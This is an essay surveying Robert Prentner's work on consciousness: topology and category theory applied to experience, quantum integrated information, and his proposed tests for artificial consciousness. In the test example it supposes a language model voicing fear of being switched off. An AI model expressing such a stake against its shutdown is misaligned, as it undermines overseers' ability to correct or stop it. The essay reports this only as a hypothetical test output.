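The signatories' ethical argument is strong, since people would have to treat a conscious machine differently from an unconscious one. They also predict that consciousness would probably give AI systems abilities far beyond what developers expect. Their only evidence is that AI systems have already surprised their developers, which doesn't show that consciousness would add anything. The signatories also had an interest in the argument, because they were asking for more support for their own field, though that doesn't make them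 wrong.

That September the president, chair and vice chair of AMCS, none of whom was Prentner, sent the United Nations a paper with a similar request. They stated that scientists don't know whether any AI system is or will be conscious.

### Two fellowships

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Prentner taught a course called "Minds as Machines" at Florida Atlantic University and worked on consciousness and AI with Schneider, a philosopher who directs the university's Center for the Future Mind.

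Prentner belonged to Christian List's chair of philosophy and decision theory at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, where philosophers use formal methods. His LMU Munich page lists his interests as the scientific study of consciousness, "mathematizing phenomenology" and the philosophy of nature. He had worked on mathematizing phenomenology since his time at Irvine.

### The shape of an experience

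Someone who looks at a lamp while listening to the rain has one experience that contains both. Philosophers call this the unity of consciousness. In *Consciousness and topologically structured phenomenal spaces* (2019), Prentner tries to make this unity precise by describing mathematical relations between "phenomenal objects", the things that appear in experience. He starts from three features of unity, including how experience is embedded in an environment and how its elements constrain one another.

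The mathematics comes from topology, which studies how regions overlap and connect without needing exact distances. The idea of connectedness roughly illustrates how this could help, though it is not Prentner's own model. A space is connected if it cannot be divided into two separate open regions. In a connected space, the lamp and the rain belong together, whereas if they belonged to two such regions, they would resemble two different people's experiences.

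In an online seminar in November 2018, Prentner combined topology with the logic of parts and wholes from his article on process metaphysics. He already called the result mathematized phenomenology, meaning the description of the structure of experience directly in mathematical terms. This approach is a sensible way to state what the unity of experience involves, but it can't explain why there is an experience at all, because a tabletop is also a connected space.

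Prentner discussed this problem with Shanna Dobson, a mathematician in California who spoke at both the first Oxford conference and the Stanford one. Their first joint work, the 2021 preprint *Perfectoid Diamonds and n-Awareness*, takes its "diamonds" from a very abstract branch of modern geometry. In their 2024 book chapter *Artistic Mediation in Mathematized Phenomenology*, they warn against a "naïve" approach that simply picks whatever mathematics fits. For instance, projective geometry describes visual perspective well, but an engineer could program it into a robot, and nobody would conclude from this alone that the robot sees anything.

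They want mathematics that is grounded in experience and suggest topology, probability and category theory as candidates, though they concede that it isn't obvious which approaches qualify. They argue that art can help by turning abstract knowledge about experience into something people feel. Picasso's *Guernica* is one painting, but it was different for a Spanish Nationalist than it is for a viewer today. Mathematics likewise has several kinds of sameness, each suited to a purpose.

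Another of their examples fails. They argue that a pillow consists of infinitely many points of size zero, so its size is infinity times zero, which is undefined. Standard measure theory doesn't calculate volume that way, and it gives an ordinary pillow a definite volume. Their broader point, that a concept like size depends on a chosen definition, doesn't depend on the example.

### Why the theories are hard to compare

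In *Explanatory profiles of models of consciousness* (2021), Camilo Miguel Signorelli, Joanna Szczotka and Prentner ask which of the dozens of theories of consciousness really compete. They compare theories by what they try to explain, how they explain it and what they count as an explanation. Two theories may look like rivals even though one is about the quality of an experience and the other is about how information becomes available across the brain. An experiment that favours the second may then provide little evidence for or against the first.

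Kleiner accepts that such differences explain some of the variety, but he thinks most of it exists because almost nothing constrains what a researcher can propose. In his view, anyone can pick a brain process, link it to consciousness and call the result a theory. If he is right, a classification will organize the theories but not reduce their number. It is still useful, because a constraint can only rule out a theory once it is clear what the theory claims.

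Signorelli, Ignacio Cea and Prentner later argued that a theory of consciousness must explain the structure of subjective experience as well as its physical correlates, and that it can do so without reducing experience to anything physical. Their example was integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with the irreducible cause-effect structure of a physical system.

### Integrated information in a quantum gate

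IIT's proponents say that consciousness belongs to whichever level, whether neurons, molecules or atoms, has the most causal power over itself. But they had defined causal power only for classical systems, and atoms obey quantum mechanics. In *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (2023), Albantakis, Prentner and Durham set out to close part of this gap. Larissa Albantakis works on IIT at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Durham is a physicist at Saint Anselm College in New Hampshire. The journal *Entropy* published the paper with "Computing" in place of "Measuring" in the title.

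The quantity they extend is φ, which measures how much a group of parts does together that it would not do if someone cut the connections between them. An XOR gate, for example, outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With inputs 1 and 0 the output is certain to be 1. If random noise replaces one of the inputs, the output is 1 only half the time. To get φ, one multiplies the intact probability by the base-2 logarithm of the intact probability divided by the cut one:

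φ = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1

A pair of separate wires, each copying one input, scores 0 because separating them changes nothing. Errors also lower the score. If the XOR gate gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, φ is 0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5), or about 0.44.

The difficult step is to separate what a part causes from what merely accompanies it. Suppose a device has inputs A and B and two outputs, a copy of A and the XOR of A and B. If B is 0, both outputs equal A, so they always match. The match comes from A, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to B. Classical IIT avoids this by giving each output its own independent random version of A and treating the outputs one at a time.

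This procedure does not work for entangled particles, because they have no complete states of their own. The device just described has a quantum counterpart, the CNOT gate, which can entangle its two outputs. Albantakis and her co-authors therefore rewrote φ in terms of density matrices, the standard mathematical description of quantum states, and changed the rule about independent outputs to allow for entanglement. They also published Python code for systems of two and three qubits, the quantum version of bits.

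Unlike an earlier quantum version by Paolo Zanardi and colleagues, their measure gives the same φ as classical IIT whenever a quantum system has a classical counterpart. The three had required this agreement from the start, so it shows that the extension is consistent but is not evidence that IIT is true. They calculated φ only for mechanisms and left open how to calculate it for a whole quantum system, which would be necessary to determine whether the system is conscious according to IIT.

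Durham had described one obstacle at Stanford in 2022. Some classical logic operations are irreversible, so a quantum network needs extra qubits to carry them out, which makes it unclear where the causal power lies.

Prentner had once suggested that proton tunnelling might influence experience, but he and his two co-authors state that this paper isn't about whether the brain needs a quantum description. Christopher Rourk, who had also spoken at Stanford, published a comment on it in *Entropy*, and the three co-authors replied there later in 2023.

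### *Mind and Matter*

Throughout these years Prentner helped edit the journal *Mind and Matter* with the physicist Harald Atmanspacher. Between 2018 and 2024 they wrote ten editorials together, on subjects including digital consciousness, panpsychism and, for its twentieth anniversary, the journal's history.

They also wrote a longer article in 2022, *Desiderata for a Viable Account of Psychophysical Correlations*, on what a good account of the links between mental and physical states must achieve. Atmanspacher is known for dual-aspect monism, the view that mind and matter are two sides of a single reality that is neither mental nor physical. Prentner reviewed a book on the subject the same year. At the time, he wrote that consciousness is prior to both mind and matter, which is close to Atmanspacher's view but gives consciousness a more basic role.

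### Beyond correlation

*Category theory in consciousness science* (2024), which Prentner published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* after his move to Shanghai, also starts from correlations. He uses the term "correlational project" for the attempt to match structures in the brain with structures in experience, and gives IIT as an example. He thinks category theory can do more than match these structures.

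A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z combine into an arrow from X to Z, and every object has an arrow to itself. A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another and preserves how the arrows combine.

Suppose a group of neurons can fire at 10, 20 or 30 pulses a second, and a person can see a light as dim, medium or bright. The firing rates form one category and the brightnesses form another. In both, an arrow leads from each level to itself and to every higher level. The table shows three ways of mapping the first category to the second.

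| Firing rate | Mapping 1 | Mapping 2 | Mapping 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | dim | dim | dim |
| 20 | medium | bright | dim |
| 30 | bright | medium | dim |
| Is it a functor? | yes | no | yes |

Mapping 2 fails because the arrow from 20 to 30 would have to become an arrow from bright to medium, and there isn't one. Mapping 3 passes, although it loses every difference in brightness. A functor on its own is therefore weak evidence that brain and experience share a structure, and researchers need a stricter condition.

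Prentner expects three benefits from category theory, and the first is progress on the hard problem. The example makes this doubtful because "cool, warm, hot" has the same arrows as "dim, medium, bright". The functor therefore doesn't explain why the neurons produce brightness rather than warmth, or why they produce any experience at all.

A richer set of relations would help with the first question. In *A relational approach to consciousness*, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021) use the Yoneda lemma, a theorem that two objects in a category are equivalent exactly when they have the same relations to all the others. At the Stanford conference, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston reported a study in which 487 people judged the similarity of 93 colours. The researchers made two independent sets of average ratings, and an algorithm matched the colours across the two sets almost perfectly without colour labels.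 This suggests that relations identify a colour very well within human experience. It doesn't show that a system with the same relations must have experiences, and averages may hide differences between individuals.

Prentner's second benefit, bringing theories together, is more convincing because others have begun to do it. At Oxford in 2019, the computer scientist Sean Tull presented a general version of IIT that includes both the classical theory and Zanardi's quantum one as special cases. In 2022 he used the same mathematical language to describe predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, so researchers can now compare its formal structure directly with IIT's.

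The third is what Prentner calls explanatory dualities. In mathematics, a duality pairs two categories with the arrows reversed, so that a result about one becomes a result about the other. If brain and experience were related like this, each could help to explain the other. But neither side of a duality has priority, so Prentner's further claim that category theory emphasises the primacy of experience needs a separate argument.

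He is more convincing when he says that researchers must first describe experience better. The three levels of brightness were easy to put into a category because they were invented for that purpose. Researchers have no agreed list of the objects and arrows in an ordinary moment of seeing a room, and without one, a functor from the brain has nothing definite to map onto. Studying the brain more closely will not supply that list. Prentner returned to the task of describing experience in his 2025 paper on mathematized phenomenology.

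## ShanghaiTech and the question of artificial consciousness (2024–2026)

Prentner left Munich for ShanghaiTech University in March 2024. He teaches mostly computer science students there, and his research covers consciousness, the philosophy of science and technology, and AI. He was still an assistant professor in September 2026, when the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced his Beijing lecture in a notice titled *Beyond Mechanism*.

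### A change of mind about language models

In May 2025, while in San Francisco for a symposium on AI and consciousness, Prentner recorded a conversation with the philosopher Matthew Segall. In the transcript, Footnotes2Plato's *It from Bit from Chit*, Prentner says that three years earlier he would have called AI "not so very interesting". This is a little surprising, because at that time he was working with Susan Schneider on consciousness and AI under the Florida fellowship.

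Using language models changed Prentner's mind. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he gave it some coding exercises, but the code it wrote didn't work. He then started his new job and ignored the subject for many months. When he tried again with GPT-4, the code worked well, and he began to wonder what cognitive abilities such systems have.

Prentner told Segall that consciousness is much more basic than the physical world, and that neither brains nor computations generate it. He wouldn't call either a language model or a brain conscious. He is interested in how a model trained on huge amounts of human writing forms representations it can use, which he sees as a first step towards an interface in Hoffman's sense.

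He also distinguishes consciousness as such from having a subjective perspective. A perspective might require something like a body, and he leaves open whether a language model's world of words could count as "embodiment light". When asked for a label, he reluctantly placed himself between panpsychism and idealism, the view that the physical world is in some way an aspect of mind.

The title of the conversation extends the physicist John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit", meaning that physical things derive from information. Prentner adds *chit*, the Sanskrit word for consciousness, because he thinks information presupposes meaning, since an answer is informative only to someone who has asked a question. Claude Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his mathematical theory of information, which works well without it. Prentner replies that anyone who wants to explain the mind can't leave it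 out. That's fair, but it shows only that Shannon's theory is incomplete as a theory of mind, not that consciousness underlies the physical world.

Prentner worries most that people will delegate so much to AI that they forget what they are good at. He considers this more urgent than AI taking over the world. He also worries that the cost of computing concentrates research in a few companies, whose business model gives them a reason to keep such questions off the agenda. He offered both as opinions in a conversation and cited no studies.

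### Describing experience and uniting the sciences

To study whether an AI system might have a subjective perspective, researchers need an account of what a perspective is. Prentner had been working on one, called mathematized phenomenology, since his time at Irvine. His article "Mathematized Phenomenology and the Science of Consciousness" appeared in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. According to ShanghaiTech University's *Mathematized phenomenology* (2025), he asks what consciousness does, meaning how experiences relate to each other and form structures, and leaves aside what it ultimately is.

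He takes four ideas from phenomenology and looks for mathematics that fits each:

- **Intentionality** is the directedness of experience towards an object. Someone who sees a cup also grasps what it is for. Prentner uses topology to model this as a fusion of several perspectives.
- **Minimal subjectivity** is the sense that an experience is "for me", even when nobody is thinking about themselves. Here he uses the mathematical notion of duality between spaces.
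- **The lifeworld** is the biological and social setting of experience, which he models through interactions between self and world.
- **Time-consciousness** is what lets a person hear a melody rather than separate notes. Husserl analysed it into retention of what has just passed, a primal impression of the present and an anticipation of what comes next.

Prentner also uses sets and relations to build a toy model of how parts of an experience could form a whole. He hopes such structures will constrain theories of the brain and perhaps link rival ones, including IIT. This work partly supplies the inventory of experience whose absence had weakened his case for category theory in 2024. But the four ideas come from one philosophical tradition, and a researcher who doubts Husserl's descriptions will also doubt the mathematics built on them.

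Later in 2025 he published "Daoist Unity of Science, the Bifurcation of Nature, and Modern Technology" in the *Journal of Contemporary Chinese Philosophy*. "Bifurcation of nature" is Whitehead's term for splitting the world into objective reality and subjective experience. According to ShanghaiTech University's summary, Prentner rejects the hope of reducing every science to quantum physics. One of his examples, from his first career, is that quantum formulas give the positions of atoms but don't explain why molecules have their particular structures. Another is that an organism's environment affects which genes are active, so control doesn't run only from genes upwards.

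He nevertheless thinks the sciences are united by consciousness. He draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that an "I think" can accompany all of a person's thoughts and so binds them into one experience. He takes his model of unity without reduction from Daoism, in which yin and yang balance each other but stay different. On this model, biology can be united with physics without being absorbed into it. Prentner also thinks AI can help unite the sciences by connecting models from different fields and revealing patterns they share.

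The Kantian step is the weak one, because Kant's "I think" unites the thoughts of a single thinker, whereas science is the work of many people, and something else has to explain why their results fit together. The summary mentions a possible test of the idea of a unified consciousness, which would gain support if technology proved that models from different sciences are equivalent. It is hard to see why, since someone who believes in a single physical world would expect the same result.

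### An interface instead of an inner light

*Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (Prentner, 2025) directly addresses machine consciousness. It appeared in the proceedings of AGI-25, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test they could pass or fail. Prentner follows him by replacing "Are AIs conscious?" with a question he considers much simpler, "Can AIs form interface representations?"

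The idea depends on a "relational substrate", a reality consisting of relations and not yet divided into individual minds. Prentner thinks that a brain or a computer inherits experience from this substrate through an interface, rather than constructing it. The system's behaviour also changes the substrate through the interface. He models the substrate as one category and the system's behaviour as another, with a functor from the first to the second.

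This is simpler than the original question only if a tester knows what the substrate is, and Prentner doesn't settle that. He takes it to be the large body of text they learned from when he discusses language models, and the quantum state before collapse when he discusses the theory that consciousness arises from collapsing quantum states. In one passage the first category stands for the system's internal representations rather than a reality outside it. A functor is also as weak a requirement here as it was for matching brain and experience.

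### The three SLP-tests

The S-test (subjective-linguistic) is based on Schneider and Edwin Turner's Artificial Consciousness Test. They proposed isolating an AI system during its development, for instance by denying it access to large parts of the internet, and seeing whether it would start talking about its own experience or puzzling over consciousness. If it did, they argued, it could not just be repeating what people had written, so the ideas would have come from its own consciousness. Prentner keeps the procedure but takes such a result to mean that the system may have access to consciousness through an interface. He changed the name because Schneider and Turner might not agree with his interpretation.

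He admits that it may be impossible to teach a system a rich vocabulary while hiding everything people have written about consciousness. Even if developers removed every explicit discussion, the concept might survive in the statistics of how people use other words, and language models are especially good at finding such implicit connections. Outsiders also don't know what data the leading models learned from. The test would also miss any conscious system that doesn't use language.

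He took inspiration for the L-test (latent-emergent) from the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory. Researchers would start with systems they believe they understand completely, put them in an unfamiliar environment and watch for unexpected ways of solving problems. They might let several copies of known AI models interact, or combine trained components that have never worked together. To pass, a system must both solve the problem and have an internal representation that drives its actions and is tuned to its own functioning.

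Prentner calls this test "ultra-liberal", since almost any behaviour that looks cognitive could count. It may also fail to distinguish experience from unconscious representation. The P-test (phenomenological-structural) is meant to help by checking whether the representation is organised as phenomenologists say experience is, and in particular whether it contains a "self".

Prentner defines a minimal self as a colimit, a construction from category theory. A colimit combines a pattern of objects into one object, and every consistent mapping from the whole pattern to another object goes through the colimit in exactly one way. With numbers ordered by size, the colimit of 2 and 5 is 5, because any number at least as large as both is at least as large as 5. In Prentner's proposal, the pattern consists of whatever prompts the system to act and changes as a result of its actions, and every action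 must pass through the colimit. A tester would search the system's causal structure for the smallest part with this property, and removing that part should severely impair performance.

This is the most concrete of the three tests, but it looks too easy to pass. Every word a language model produces goes through its final layer, and removing that layer would break the model. Each new word then becomes part of the input and changes what the layer computes next. The final layer therefore seems to fit the description fairly well, but hardly anyone would call it a self. Prentner also asks whether the system distinguishes itself from the world, which might exclude such cases, but he doesn't say how to measure this.

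### A language model as an example

Prentner illustrates the tests with a GPT-style language model. The tester freezes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), disconnects it from the internet, and gives it a text channel and later a simple robotic body.

He expects the model to talk about souls, qualia or its fear of being switched off on the S-test. Since most current models have been trained on text about these things, he adds a requirement from Schneider's later work that researchers must be able to trace how the network produces statements about them. He doubts that the statements in turn affect the substrate, which here is the body of text.

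In the L-test, the frozen model controls robots on tasks it has never seen. The tester can change the physical constants, randomise the layout or invent new rewards, and must then check that a rich internal representation explains any success. The P-test assesses how much structure this representation has and whether all of the model's actions pass through a self.

Prentner calls all of this a sketch. He tested no model and reports no results. He moves from each stage to the next by supposing that the model has passed, and his summary table lists what testers would still need to check. The example shows why he wants three tests. A model might talk about feelings but form no useful picture of itself when given a body, while a robot controller might pass the other two tests without using language.

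Prentner hopes that the three tests together "might be a good indicator" of interfaces through which experience happens. He describes them as usable whatever one's metaphysics. That is true in practice, but how to interpret a pass depends on what one already believes about consciousness. He concedes that panpsychists would learn little from a pass, because they already believe that everything is conscious. Someone who thinks only living things can be conscious could say that the P-test detects only representation. A pass is therefore evidence of consciousness mainly for people who already accept the interface view.

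Prentner also relates the tests to other theories. According to attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention and describes that model as awareness. He speculates that an AI controller that learned such a model could pass all three tests. IIT's measure of integration is impossible to compute for large networks, so he offers the tests as a more practical substitute, though failing them wouldn't refute IIT. He thinks high intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing.

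### Q-networks

Prentner was more cautious in *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*. He wants to describe the structure of a possible first-person perspective without first deciding what consciousness is made of. His basic tool is the Q-network, which is unrelated to the Q-learning used to train AI systems.

A Q-network consists of a set of possible experiential states and a rule, the kernel, that relates each state to every other. The relation can be a probability, a degree of similarity or a yes or no. One example is the table of transitions between red and green from conscious agent theory, and Prentner acknowledges the resemblance to his earlier work with Hoffman.

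The simplest case, with two states and fixed transitions, has four possible kernels: each state stays the same, the two swap, both go to the first state, or both go to the second. With *n* states there are *n*ⁿ such kernels, so three states allow 27. Only *n*! of them can be run backwards, which is six for three states. Prentner lets different actions correspond to different kernels, so what could come next depends on what the agent does.

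A robot with one memory cell that flips between on and off is a Q-network too. When asked whether this robot would be minimally conscious, Prentner replies that it has too little structure for a clear answer. He prefers to ask how much of the relevant structure a system has. This is a reasonable way to compare systems, but it leaves open whether any amount of structure is enough for experience.

### Fifty points that merge into one

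To show how the method could work, Prentner built a small computer model. He generated an artificial series of 50 points, each with five features, which could stand for sensor readings, brain activity or the memory states of an AI. He then reduced the five features to three dimensions using principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps as much of the variation as possible. Each point in the resulting space counts as one state of a Q-network.

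Next he compared every pair of points by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two points lie in the same direction from the origin, 0 if the directions are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. He linked any two points whose similarity reached a threshold, which he gradually lowered.

Four arrows on paper are enough to see the effect. A points at 0°, B at 20°, C at 60° and D at 110°.

| Threshold | Linked pairs | Separate groups |
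|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 4 |
| 0.90 | A–B | 3 |
| 0.70 | A–B, B–C | 2 |
| 0.60 | A–B, B–C, C–D | 1 |

In Prentner's model, the objects of a category are cliques, which are groups of points that are all linked to one another. An arrow runs from each clique to every larger clique that contains it. Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.74 increases the number of cliques that can't be enlarged from 11 to 32, and their average size from 2.27 to 3.97 points.

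He interprets the separate groups as "islands of experience". As the threshold falls, they merge until only one remains, which he calls a single experiential field. He also counts loops, whose number peaks at a threshold of about 0.65, and takes them as a sign that the field is unified but still ambiguous. He treats lowering the threshold as loosening attention and raising it as sharpening attention. The general pattern held when he replaced principal component analysis with a random projection.

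Any data set, even fifty days of weather readings, forms one group at a threshold of −1, because every pair is then linked. The merger is therefore uninformative, and only the threshold at which it happens could distinguish one system from another. Merging is also a loose kind of unity, since A and D in the example above end up in the same group although their similarity is −0.34.

Prentner describes the merger as a marker for the colimit, the construction he had used for the self in 2025. This isn't strictly right in the category of cliques, because an object that contains all the others would have to be one clique of all the points. The four arrows form such a clique only once the threshold has dropped to −0.34. Prentner does say in a footnote that the link between these counts and category theory is a rule of thumb from one example, not a theorem.

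He also acknowledges the model's other limits. The data are artificial. He removed the order in time before calculating the groups, so the model doesn't capture time-consciousness. Nothing in it separates self from world, and he says a self needs more than connectedness. The "actions" are changes the analyst makes to the threshold, whereas a real agent would have to change its own data by acting. He suggests comparing recordings from before and after an agent intervenes in its surroundings, but hasn't done so.

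Prentner's structural markers show how richly a system relates its possible states to each other, but he writes that they "do not operationalize consciousness itself". A year earlier he had introduced the SLP-tests as a way to operationalize consciousness through observable criteria, so his stated aim had become more modest. He hasn't withdrawn the tests, but in 2026 he describes them as testing dimensions of AI interfaces, which is more defensible. He also recognizes that the stronger description is hard to support, because checking a marker requires systems already known to be conscious or not, and a machine might behave in sophisticated ways without experiencing anything.

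### Sapporo, Bamberg and Beijing

Between the two papers, Prentner led the sixth Models of Consciousness conference, held at Hokkaido University in Sapporo from 30 September to 4 October 2025. AMCS organised it with the university's centre for research on human nature, AI and neuroscience. Prentner had expected about forty people, and nearly a hundred came, many of them from Japan, South Korea and China. The programme included eight invited lectures, 44 parallel talks and eight long discussion sessions on topics that participants proposed and voted on online. One of the most popular questions was whether consciousness requires biology.

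Schneider was among the invited speakers, and artificial consciousness was one of the three main themes. Prentner concluded that the question of AI is unavoidable, "for better or worse", and that researchers owe policymakers clear, testable criteria. He reports that the experts disagreed, and that the discussions showed that no single test is sufficient, but that they agreed on the need for caution and for openness about how AI systems are built. These conclusions are sensible, but they offer little help to a policymaker who must decide about a particular system.

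From November 2025 to March 2026, BAMΞ, a research initiative on mathematical consciousness science in Bamberg, ran four workshops on mathematical phenomenology with close to 500 registered participants. The organisers listed Prentner as an invited speaker at the *State of the Art in Mathematics and Phenomenology Workshop*, with a talk called "Mathematized Phenomenology as Transcendental Interface to the World". A research community now exists around his approach, including Larissa Albantakis, his co-author on quantum IIT, whom the initiative also listed as a speaker.

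For the Beijing lecture, scheduled for 17 September 2026, Prentner returned to process metaphysics. According to his abstract, strictly mechanistic explanations can't account for the qualitative structure of experience, and the science of consciousness needs several kinds of explanation. He recommends mathematical models alongside biological ones that start from the autonomy of living things. The biological approach is in tension with the paper on SLP-tests, in which he dismissed the division between living and non-living as an artifact of representation. If that division is only a feature of our interface, he still has to explain why the autonomy of organisms should be especially relevant to consciousness.
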